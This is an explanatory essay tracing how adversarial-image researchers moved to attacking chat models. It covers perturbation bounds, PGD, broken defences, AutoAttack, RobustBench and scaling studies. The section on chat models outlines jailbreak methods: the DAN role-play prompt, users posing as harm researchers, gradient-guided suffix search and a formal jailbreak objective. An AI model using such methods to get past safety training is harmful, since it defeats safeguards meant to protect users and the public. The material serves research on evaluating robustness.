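# Why adversarial-image researchers turned to attacking language models

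## Perturbed images and jailbreak prompts

Adversarial machine learning is the study of inputs designed to make machine-learning models fail. For about ten years, most people in the field worked on images. They changed a photograph's pixels by amounts too small to notice, which caused an image classifier, a model that assigns each picture to one category from a fixed list, to choose the wrong category. In 2023, many of these researchers began writing papers on jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a chat model such as ChatGPT produce content its developers trained it to refuse.

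By 2025 the shift from images to language models was clear enough that Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) could take it as the starting point of *Position* and argue about its drawbacks. Two of the four, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had spent years working on adversarial images. Robey's timeline in *Robustness in the age of LLMs*, a lecture for students at the University of Pennsylvania, starts robustness to small perturbations in 2012 and jailbreaking in 2023. Rando and colleagues trace the field back further, to a 2004 talk on getting junk mail past a spam filter, and a handful of researchers had been attacking text classifiers and question-answering systems since 2017. In 2023, most of the field's effort moved to language models.

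### Adversarial examples and the perturbation bound

An adversarial example is an input deliberately constructed to make a model behave wrongly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to a correctly classified picture that would make a network give it a label of their choosing. They got AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, to label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich", and the altered pictures were hard to tell from the originals by eye. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, work they had presented in 2013, used gradients in a similar way to evade several kinds of classifier. Their motive was security rather than vision.

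The word "deliberately" matters in the definition because networks tolerate accidental damage quite well. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, and the classifier still got about half of them right. Changes less than a tenth as large, computed to fool the classifier, reduced its accuracy to zero.

In the image literature, the term usually also requires that the altered input stay close to a natural one. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines it that way. Researchers make "close" precise with a perturbation bound, a limit on how far the attacker may change the image. The most common kind limits each colour value separately. A digital picture stores red, green and blue values for every pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and a bound of 8/255 lets the attacker move each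 number up or down by at most 8. Mathematicians call this an ℓ∞ ("l-infinity") bound because it restricts the largest single change, regardless of how many values change.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a reason for bounding changes this way. An 8-bit image discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a sensible classifier should not react to differences below that. A bound of 8/255 is well above this threshold and relies on the looser claim that the picture still looks the same to a person. Some limit is necessary, because if an attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, the answer "dog" would be correct and the attack would show nothing. Rando and colleagues call resistance within the bound necessary but not sufficient for real robustness. A shorter workshop version, *Adversarial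 ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), adds that the vast majority of research stayed with this narrow problem even though others had proposed wider ones.

Given a bound on how much an attacker may alter each image, researchers can measure a model's robust accuracy, which is the share of test images it still classifies correctly under any alteration within that bound. In practice, they estimate it by running a particular attack and counting the images the model still gets right. If the estimate is wrong, it can only be too high, because a better attack might have caused more errors.

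Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients, while one with black-box access sees only the outputs, which may be a score for every category or just the final label. A black-box attacker can still use white-box methods through transfer, which means finding an adversarial example on one model and using it on another. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) describes the usual procedure, in which the attacker obtains or builds a surrogate model, runs a gradient attack on it, and sends the result to the real target.

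Szegedy and colleagues had already found that attacks can transfer between networks. Digits they altered to fool one small network fooled others at rates from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair. For one pair the rate was about 20%, while larger random noise fooled the second network on none of the digits.

### The attacker's problem and projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the attacker's task as one formula:

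$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

Here x is the original picture, y its correct label, θ the model's weights, δ the change to the picture, and S the set of changes that the bound permits. L is the loss, which training normally reduces and which is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and looks for the permitted change that makes the loss as large as possible.

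Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard method for this search. Its update rule is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

and one run goes as follows.

1. Start from the picture plus a random change that lies within the bound.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For every colour value, this gives the direction in which a small change would raise the loss.
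3. Move every colour value by a fixed step α in that direction. Only the sign of the gradient counts (the "sgn" in the formula), so all values move by the same amount.
4. Wherever a value has now strayed further from the original than the bound allows, set it back to the edge of the allowed range. This is the projection, written Π.
5. Return to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, Mądry and colleagues used a bound of 8 and steps of 2. Seven steps in a constant direction would move a value 14 from its starting point, so the projection is often needed to keep it within the bound. A single step with no random start is the older "fast gradient sign method" of Goodfellow and colleagues.

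Such a climb is not guaranteed to find the worst change, since the loss surface of a neural network has many separate peaks. To see how much this mattered, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from random points 100,000 times on each image they tested. The runs ended at different peaks of nearly the same height. The researchers conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but granted that their search could have missed an isolated higher peak.

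The same formula gives a defence called adversarial training. The developer runs the attack on the training images and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked images. The table shows what Mądry and colleagues measured on a CIFAR-10 network they trained this way.

| Attack (bound 8/255) | Attacker's access | Images still classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| One gradient step | White-box | 56.1% |
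| PGD, 7 steps | White-box | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | White-box | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, on a separately trained copy | Black-box, by transfer | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps, on a network with ordinary training | Black-box, by transfer | 86.0% |

The network's robust accuracy is at most 45.8%, the lowest figure in the column, although the last row alone would suggest that the problem was solved. Reporting the one-step result would have overstated robust accuracy by ten points. The defence also reduced accuracy on clean pictures, where the same design reached 95.2% with ordinary training.

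### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear score to explain how changes too small to see can alter a classifier's output. A linear score multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. If there are n inputs, the average weight has size m, and each input may change by up to ε, an attacker can move the score by as much as ε × m × n. The possible change in the score therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though ε stays the same.

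A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 inputs, which we can scale to run from 0 to 1. Suppose every weight in a linear model is either 0.01 or −0.01. The attacker raises each input that has a positive weight by 8/255, about 0.031, and lowers each input that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each input then adds only 0.01 × 0.031, or roughly 0.0003, to the score, but all 3,072 together add about 0.96, and no pixel has visibly changed. If the model answers "dog" for scores above zero and "cat" for scores below, the attack can raise a picture's score from −0.5 to about 0.46 and change its label from "cat" to "dog". If the attacker had chosen the directions at random, the contributions would mostly have cancelled, and the score would typically have moved by less than 0.02, under a fiftieth as far. Szegedy and colleagues saw the same kind of contrast between computed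 changes and noise.

For a linear model, a single gradient step that uses the whole allowance is the best possible attack, because the gradient is the same everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. They used a much looser bound, a quarter of the brightness range, and the classifier's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

They also argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because they are close to linear near any one picture. Later evidence has weakened this claim. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a picture and its adversarial counterpart lie in different linear pieces of the network, with more bends along the adversarial direction than along a random one. The arithmetic above shows how thousands of tiny changes can combine, but it doesn't settle why deep networks fail.

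### Chat models, refusals and jailbreaks

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words and word pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and computes a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A chat model is a language model with further training and a set format, in which the application places special markers around each message to separate the user's words from the model's. Users can type anything in their own messages but cannot change the markers or the model's earlier replies.

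Language models learn to refuse requests during further training. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) explain in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that a model trained only on internet text tends not to follow instructions and reproduces the abuse and profanity in its sources. Developers therefore tune it on examples of instructions with good answers, then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's outputs and training makes the preferred kind more probable. If the judges prefer a polite refusal over bomb-making instructions, the model becomes likely to refuse such requests. This training changes what the model tends to write but does not necessarily remove what it learned before.

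A jailbreak is an input that gets the refused content anyway. The early ones were the work of ordinary users with no algorithm. Carlini and colleagues mention people who posed as researchers on language-model harms and asked ChatGPT to help write test cases of what a model should not say. Another, which Robey shows in full, instructs the model to play a character named DAN, short for "do anything now", who has no rules. Robey then puts the jailbreaker's task in a form that anyone from the image field would recognise:

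$$\max_{P} \Pr\left[\mathrm{JB}(\mathrm{LLM}(P), G) = 1\right]$$

P is the prompt, G is the attacker's goal, and JB is a judge that returns 1 if the model's response is the kind of objectionable content G specifies and 0 otherwise. The attacker looks for the prompt most likely to produce a 1. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve their goal, replaces robust accuracy as the metric.

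The formula resembles the one for images, but it no longer includes the set S. Rando and colleagues explain that whether an image classifier's answer is wrong depends on the input, so the input must stay near the original. A developer, however, wants a language model never to produce bomb instructions, whatever the user types, so an attacker may use any prompt. The classifier's loss no longer applies either, because it relies on a label to determine whether an answer is right. Researchers must instead build a judge of objectionable text, and Robey lists the options in use: checking the response for a particular string, using a second language model as the judge, or training a classifier for the purpose.

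The transfer of methods from images to text was held up because an attacker cannot change a token by a small amount. Pixels are also discrete, since each colour value is a whole number, but the values have an order, and 128 looks almost the same as 127. An attacker can therefore calculate as if they were continuous and round off at the end with little loss. Tokens have no such order. The model converts each one into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the attacker can compute a gradient with respect to that list. However, a small step along the gradient arrives at a point that corresponds to no token, and the nearest real token may have a quite different effect. Carlini and colleagues concluded that ordinary gradient descent was unlikely to work on text.

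The number of possible prompts doesn't explain why jailbreaks are hard to search for, because there are far more ways to perturb an image. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are more than 10^89 prompts of twenty tokens. A 32 by 32 picture has up to 17 permitted settings for each of its 3,072 values at a bound of 8/255, or roughly 10^3,780 variants. PGD can still search these variants effectively because the effect of a small change helps predict the effect of a larger one.

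### Three things that can migrate

"Migration" can refer to people, to methods or to norms of evidence, and these need not travel together.

Some researchers moved from image attacks to language models. Ludwig Schmidt co-wrote both the 2017 paper by Mądry and colleagues and the 2023 paper by Carlini and colleagues. Mądry and colleagues tested their network with Carlini's image attack. Carlini now works at Anthropic, where, according to MATS's short profile *Nicholas Carlini*, he studies "what bad things you could do with, or do to, language models".

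The methods were harder to transfer. In the slides for his talk *Are aligned language models adversarially aligned?*, Carlini begins with a picture of a dog and the directions in which its label changes to "truck", then asks whether the same techniques can test a chat model. Researchers kept the habit of writing down a loss, using its gradient and trying the result on other models, but PGD itself did not carry over to text. The search for jailbreak suffixes that Carlini, Andy Zou and others published in July 2023 uses the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens. *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, by Zou, Wang and colleagues, still starts its explanation for newcomers with pixels.

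The main standard of evidence in adversarial-image research is that anyone who proposes a defence must test it with attacks designed against that defence. The field adopted this standard after years of failed defences. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) names faulty evaluations, which later work had to correct, as a major impediment to more robust networks, and it raised the problem just as attacks on chat models were becoming effective. People can use attack code without following the standard, and a newcomer may never have heard of it. ICLR Blogposts' *do not write jailbreak papers* reminds researchers who propose jailbreak defences that the computer-vision era left them compilations of lessons on this point.

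## How image researchers learned to test defences, 2013–2022

In 2013, Biggio and colleagues sorted attackers by how much they know about the system they attack, and Szegedy and colleagues showed how easily image networks fail. Other researchers then proposed many ways to make networks classify altered pictures correctly, but most tested their ideas only against existing attacks. None of these defences had held up by the spring of 2017, and several groups turned to what looked like an easier task, detecting altered pictures and rejecting them.

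### Detectors that fell with the classifier

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors of adversarial examples, taken from seven papers. Following Biggio and colleagues, they tested each detector against three kinds of attacker. The first doesn't know that a detector exists. The second knows what kind of detector it is and how the developer trained it, but has no access to the trained version. The third knows everything about the detector, including its parameters.

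Because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack, six of the ten detectors did much worse than their inventors had reported, even against an attacker who was unaware of them. One detector, which read the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of the pictures that simple attacks produced. Against the stronger attack it caught 81%, and it also flagged 28% of natural pictures.

The informed attacker did more damage. One design placed a second network beside the classifier to judge whether a picture had been altered, and on handwritten digits it caught 98% of attacks that ignored it. Carlini and Wagner merged the two networks into a single function, G. It leaves the classifier's raw score for every ordinary category as it is and adds one extra category, "adversarial", with the score

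$$s_{\text{adv}} = (1 + d)\,\max_k s_k$$

Here s_k is the classifier's raw score for ordinary category k, and d is the detector's score, which is positive when the detector classifies the picture as altered. Suppose the highest ordinary score is 10. A detector score of 0.5 gives the extra category a score of 15, so G chooses it. A detector score of −0.5 gives the extra category 5, so G chooses the ordinary category. Any picture that G places in a wrong ordinary category has therefore got past both the classifier and the detector, and the attacker can search for one with the same algorithm as before. The search succeeded every time. The average change to the picture, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

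The detector that was hardest to bypass ran the classifier 30 times, randomly switching off parts of it each time, and flagged a picture if the answers varied. When Carlini and Wagner attacked it by merging it with the classifier, it still caught 60% of the attacks. An evaluator who stopped there would have reported a fairly good defence. Carlini and Wagner looked for the reason and found that the detector's output varied too widely for the search to balance it against the size of the change. They dropped the merged function, fixed a set of randomly thinned copies of the network, and searched for a change that fooled all the copies, which succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the changes had to be about five times larger than without the defence, but they were still invisible. Carlini and Wagner called this the only detector of the ten that was "not completely broken".

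Another detector relied on a quirk of the MNIST handwritten digits, whose border pixels are almost always exactly zero. Attacks tend to disturb these pixels slightly, and the detector picked up that disturbance. On CIFAR-10, where image borders are not blank, it found no difference between natural and altered pictures.

### Hiding the gradient without removing the weakness

As projected gradient descent became the usual test, some new defences seemed to resist it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) that many of these defences only stopped the attacker from computing a useful gradient. Images that fooled the classifier still existed within the permitted bound.

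Suppose a defence rounds every colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the nearest tenth before the classifier receives it. Values of 0.439, 0.44 and 0.441 all become 0.4. Because such tiny changes don't affect the output, the gradient is zero and an attack that relies on it makes no progress. But a change of 8/255, about 0.031, takes 0.44 to 0.471, which rounds to 0.5. The classifier's input has then changed by 0.1, about three times as much as the attacker changed the pixel.

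To get around this, Athalye and his co-authors used the Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. A program normally computes a gradient in two passes: it runs the input forward through the network to obtain the loss, then works backward from the loss to the input. The attacker leaves the defence in place on the forward pass. On the backward pass, the attacker substitutes a smooth function that behaves roughly like it. If the defence is a preprocessing step g that returns nearly the same picture, the simplest substitute is a function that returns its input unchanged, which gives

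$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

where f is the classifier and x̂ the current picture. In practice the attacker rounds the picture, computes the classifier's gradient at the rounded version, and applies that gradient to the original. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more of them, but over many steps the errors matter little. Substituting the smooth function on both passes worked far less well or not at all.

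The researchers distinguished three ways a defence can spoil the gradient. The table gives one example of each, with the accuracy its inventors reported under attack and its accuracy under the new attack, all at a bound of about 8/255.

| What goes wrong | Example | How the attacker responds | Reported | Re-tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient is missing or incorrect | Thermometer encoding, which turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros, with adversarial training | Approximate backward pass | 80% | 30% |
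| Gradient changes at random | Resizing and padding the picture at random | Average the gradient over many random draws | 32.8% | 0% |
| Gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes over a very long computation | PixelDefend, which redraws the picture with a generative model | Approximate backward pass | 46% | 9% |

The 30% for thermometer encoding is below the roughly 50% that adversarial training reaches without it, so the encoding had made the network weaker. There was a warning sign in the inventors' own results, where attacks transferred from another model cut accuracy to 67% but their white-box attack left it at 80%. An attacker with full access can do everything an outsider can, so a white-box attack that does worse than a transferred one must be working badly. Athalye and colleagues listed other signs of a badly working attack: a single gradient step beats many steps, random guessing finds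 errors that the gradient search misses, or accuracy stays above zero when the attacker can change the picture without limit.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested the defences in all nine papers at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and one in part. The two that held up were the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues and a close variant. Because the test included every eligible paper, the count is a fair measure of how reliable published claims were that year.

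### The rules of 2019

So many careful people got this wrong partly because machine-learning researchers are used to a different kind of test. They measure every model on the same data, which they have held back from training. In the talk *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini showed the difference as a change to one line of code. The usual line evaluates the model on `x_test`, and the new one evaluates it on `A(x_test, model)`, where A is the attack. Since the attack takes the model as an input, every new defence needs new test data, and a stored collection of old adversarial examples isn't enough.

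In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues turned this experience into written advice on testing defences. The group included some researchers known for attacks and others known for defences, among them Mądry and Goodfellow, and published the guide so that others could amend it.

It first asks for a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may do. Without one, nobody can show that a claim of robustness is false. Researchers must assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. A defender may still keep a secret if it is easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. Random numbers generated afresh for each picture meet this test, but a fixed random vector added to the network's output does not, because an attacker can work it out by subtraction. Critics must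 also keep to the threat model, so breaking a defence with larger changes than it claims to resist does not refute the claim.

The guide's central requirement is an adaptive attack, in which the inventors of a defence, once it is final, ask what could defeat it and try as hard as they can to do so. Running existing attacks at their default settings is not enough, because other people tuned them on other defences. The attack must also run long enough that doubling the number of steps does not raise its success rate. The inventors should also release their code and the trained model. Re-implementing the 2018 conference defences had taken Athalye's team five times as long as attacking them.

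Carlini and colleagues also warned readers not to treat their checklist as proof that a defence worked. A defence could pass every item and still be useless, and some of the strongest defences of the time, including adversarial training, did not meet every item.

### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

The advice changed practice more than results. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reported that inventors had tried adaptive attacks on almost none of their defences in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then circumvented all thirteen of the recent defences they took from three major conferences. They had chosen papers that illustrated different ideas, so the result does not estimate how often defences fail in general. It does show that an adaptive test by the inventors was weak evidence that a defence worked. Many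 had reused an attack that someone else had designed against an earlier defence.

One of the thirteen was another detector, which added random noise to a picture and checked whether the classifier's scores shifted. Its inventors reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. It worked because some ordinary attacks produce pictures that the network misclassifies with abnormally high confidence, and others stop right at the border between two categories, where a little noise changes the answer. Tramèr and colleagues searched for altered pictures whose scores matched those of a real picture from the wrong category. These pictures were neither classified with abnormal confidence nor unusually close to a border, so they looked normal to the detector. When the researchers also averaged over the noise, the detection rate fell to zero.

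Another defence, k-Winners-Take-All, destroyed the gradient on purpose. It kept only the largest values in each layer and set the rest to zero, so a tiny change in the input could switch many values on or off. Its inventors reported 50.0% accuracy under attack when they combined it with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss near a picture and saw flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, where the gradient at any one point is almost useless to an attacker. They averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the picture to recover the overall slope, and after 100 attack steps accuracy was 0.16%.

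The attacks used existing techniques, and most were simpler than the ones the defences' inventors had tried. But no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A month later, Croce and Hein at the University of Tübingen nevertheless published an automated test, AutoAttack, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020). They had noticed that even researchers who tried to follow the guidelines often got their evaluations wrong, and they blamed the amount of hand-tuning involved. AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts a picture as correctly classified only if all four fail on it.

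Two of the four are improved versions of projected gradient descent. They choose their own step size, starting at twice the perturbation bound. At set checkpoints they halve it if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving, and then continue from the best point found. The two versions differ in the loss they maximise. One uses the ordinary training loss, which has a weakness: when a network is extremely confident, the gradient of this loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. A developer can bring this about by multiplying all the scores by a large constant, which changes none of the network's answers. Croce and Hein therefore gave the other version a new loss,

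$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

where z_y is the score of the correct category and the denominator is the gap between the highest score and the third highest. If every score grows tenfold, the tens cancel and the loss stays the same. (AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at nine chosen wrong categories in turn.) For one network in their tests the attack with the training loss left 89.48% of pictures correctly classified, and the attack with the new loss left none.

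The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change to the image that alters its predicted label. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that bring the image closer to being misclassified. It uses only the network's scores, so a spoiled gradient doesn't affect it.

Croce and Hein ran the test on 49 published models that involved no randomness. In 48 of them, accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. In the remaining model it was 0.03 points higher, and that model's developers had used an attack that needed far more computation.

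RobustBench is the public ranking built on this test. By 2022 it covered more than 120 defence models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), which proposed assembling the set of attacks by program instead of by hand. RobustBench lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack next to the best known estimate of its accuracy, which can be corrected when another attack does better. The ranking let anyone compare two defences without relying on their inventors' claims, and researchers used it to track the field's progress after 2020.

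Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as a minimum test, and it could overstate a defence's robustness. It reduced the k-Winners-Take-All defence's accuracy under attack to 18.50%, showing that the reported 52.4% was wrong, but an attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed for that defence had already reduced it to 0.16%. The comparison is rough because the two teams started from slightly different reported figures. Randomised defences also needed different settings, with gradients averaged over 20 draws and the FAB attack left out, so someone still had to examine the defence before running the test. Because the test is fixed and public, developers can tune a model to pass it, knowingly or not, much as a network trained on one attack can learn to resist only that attack.

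Researchers could test image defences by program because attacks on images take little computation. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, point out that this use of programs is unusual in computer security, where skilled people find most of the best attacks. For image classifiers, a short program running projected gradient descent did far better than any person could. They also complain that most defences for chat models no longer face strong adaptive attacks.

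### Was the standard too strict?

In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) criticise this standard for requiring defences to be almost perfect while letting attack papers make generous assumptions. They say reviewers had seen so many defences fail that they rejected new ones on suspicion, and that attackers were normally assumed to have full access to the model, even where no real attacker would. Their example is an attack on a system that flags improper access to hospital records. The attacker was assumed to be a staff member who had the model's parameters and could see at least 30% of the week's access requests, about 24,700 of them, although a physician who works every day sees perhaps 140 patients a week. They think the community should have defended whole systems, in which monitoring could catch an attacker who sends thousands of odd queries, rather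 than isolated models.

This is a reasonable complaint about which claims are worth making. It is a weaker excuse for the defences that were broken, because their inventors had claimed robustness against an attacker with full access, and the re-tests checked only those claims. The bar was also low by the standards of security. In his talk, Carlini noted that cryptographers design a cipher so that an attack succeeds with probability 2^−128 and consider it broken at 2^−127. A defence for an image classifier typically let the attacker succeed about half the time, and people called it broken only when the attacker succeeded every time.

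## Slow progress on the image benchmark, 2020–2026

After 2020, the best scores on RobustBench rose slowly. Its largest table covers CIFAR-10 under changes of up to 8/255 per colour value. The network of Mądry and colleagues classified 45.8% of pictures correctly under their own strongest attack and scores 44.04% in this table. Peng and colleagues reached 71% in 2023. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) raised the record to 73.71%, which was still the highest score in a copy of RobustBench from April 2026.

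| Published | Extra training pictures | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 (Mądry and colleagues) | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Real photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| October 2020 | Real photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| March 2021 | Real photographs | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2023 (Peng and colleagues) | 50 million synthetic | 93.27% | 71.07% |
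| 2024 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Robust accuracy rose by almost 22 percentage points in a little over three years to October 2020, but by fewer than 8 points in the next three and a half years. The best network has a robust accuracy of 73.71%, so it still misclassifies 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under attack, including about 630 that it misclassifies without an attack.

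The newest models in the April 2026 copy of the table date from 2024. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 robust models in the table in July 2026, all from 2018 to 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks the network of Bartoldson and colleagues first. Someone may have published a higher score elsewhere, since the table covers only models its maintainers have added.

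Bunzel names a different network as the most robust, at 75.28%. It is the record network with an extra operation, MeanSparse, added after training. RobustBench's best estimate for this network is 73.10%, because a stronger attack that uses the approximate backward pass of Athalye and colleagues found more errors. That is 0.6 points below the record network without MeanSparse, so the apparent gain came from a weak test.

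### What raised the scores

Extra training data produced much of the improvement in robust accuracy. In October 2020, Gowal and colleagues published two versions of one network design, WideResNet-70-16. The version trained only on CIFAR-10 images has a robust accuracy of 57.14%, and the version also trained on other photographs has 65.87%. Developers later replaced the extra photographs with images from generative models. The same design reached 64.20% with a million synthetic images, 66.10% with 100 million, and 70.69% with 50 million from a better generator. The training recipes also changed between these entries, so the data doesn't account for all of the gain.

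Robust networks also became more accurate on ordinary pictures, although they still trail networks not trained to resist attacks. Bunzel found that the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models correctly classify 93.65% of unaltered pictures on average, while the best ordinary classifier gets 99.5% right. Across 96 robust models, accuracy is on average 7.6 percentage points lower than that of ordinary networks of the same design, though for 55 of them Bunzel had to use the accuracy of an ordinary network with a related design.

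### What more computing power would buy

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that adversarial training with the usual ten attack steps per picture takes about nine times as much compute as ordinary training. Two studies examined how far the record would rise if developers used more compute.

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10. They varied the size of the network from 36 million to 266 million parameters and the number of attack steps during training from 1 to 10. They also varied the loss, the length of training and the activation function (the simple function each unit applies to its input), and they trained with and without a million synthetic pictures. They then grouped the networks by compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in training, took the most robust network at each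 of 19 levels, and fitted a curve:

$$\text{accuracy} = C \times (\text{operations})^{\alpha}$$

The exponent α for accuracy was 0.01, so ten times as much compute multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or about 1.023, which would raise a network from 60% to 61.4%. Carbon emissions had an exponent of 0.95, so the same increase in compute would raise emissions about ninefold.

The curve describes only the recipes that Debenedetti and colleagues tried. Taken literally, it implies that going from 60% to 71% would require about 20 million times the compute, although the exponent is rounded and the figure is very rough. Peng and colleagues had already reached 71%, with fifty times as many synthetic pictures. Debenedetti and colleagues noted that extra compute helped much more when training included synthetic data.

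They also struggled to match published results. Their best network reached 60.14%. One recipe they copied had a published score of 63.58%, but their version reached only 59.92%, even after they repeatedly checked the code and settings. By their own curve, a hundredfold increase in compute would add less than the missing 3.7 points. They suspected that such methods depend on small details of the training set-up. They did not have the resources to train each network several times, so they give no confidence intervals.

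Bartoldson and colleagues, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, studied synthetic data in much more detail. (Bhavya Kailkhura worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent.) They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures. The pictures came from seven generator settings of different quality. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and is zero when they match. Their settings ranged from 35.54 to 1.65. One of the three laws they fitted has the form

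$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where L is the loss on test pictures, combining performance with and without an attack, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training pictures. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the data grows. E remains however much the developer spends. B and E also depend on the quality of the synthetic pictures. The other two laws, which have different forms, gave similar advice.

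Under the law, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate when the synthetic data is good. Earlier record networks had been too large for the amount of data they were trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of compute as the 70.69% network, which has 267 million parameters, to train a 79-million-parameter network on more images. The smaller network reached 71.59%. Their larger run then set the record. These results are good evidence for the law at scales close to those where they fitted it.

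The law's long-range predictions are much less certain. With unlimited data of perfect quality, the law predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues put human performance at about 90% too, and matching it would take roughly 10^30 operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. Under their assumptions, training Llama 7B, a language model from Meta, took about 4 × 10^22 operations, some 25 million times fewer. Their record run used a little over 10^21, so the prediction extends almost nine orders of magnitude beyond anything they trained. It also assumes the same type of network and training method throughout. Both studies found that compute alone was a poor way forward and called for better methods.

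### Pictures that no longer fit their labels

A ceiling of 90% would be strange if the attacked pictures still looked the same to people, so Bartoldson and colleagues checked the 2,629 attacked pictures that their record network had misclassified. Three members of the research team labelled them, as did GPT-4, an OpenAI model that accepts images. The three people chose the original label about 64% of the time on average. Assuming that people would label the other 7,371 pictures correctly, the researchers estimated overall human accuracy at 90.46%.

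The researchers classified 727 of the pictures as invalid because at most one of the four raters had chosen the original label, and none had done so with high confidence. Some of these pictures showed nothing recognisable. In 39% of the invalid pictures, the network and most of the raters gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had produced a plausible picture of something else. Gaziv and colleagues had earlier found that attacks fool people more easily when the network under attack is robust. This makes sense, because a network that ignores meaningless pixel patterns can only be fooled by changes that alter what the picture seems to show.

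Leaving out the invalid pictures raises the network's score to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%, but the gap between them stays at about 17 points. Invalid pictures can therefore explain why nobody should expect 100% on this benchmark, but not why networks do worse than people.

The sample was only three raters, all from the research team, who had a stake in the result. The attack also targeted the network, so the 90% does not measure how well people would do against changes designed to fool them. The figure agrees with the ceiling in the fitted law, which is encouraging but could partly be chance.

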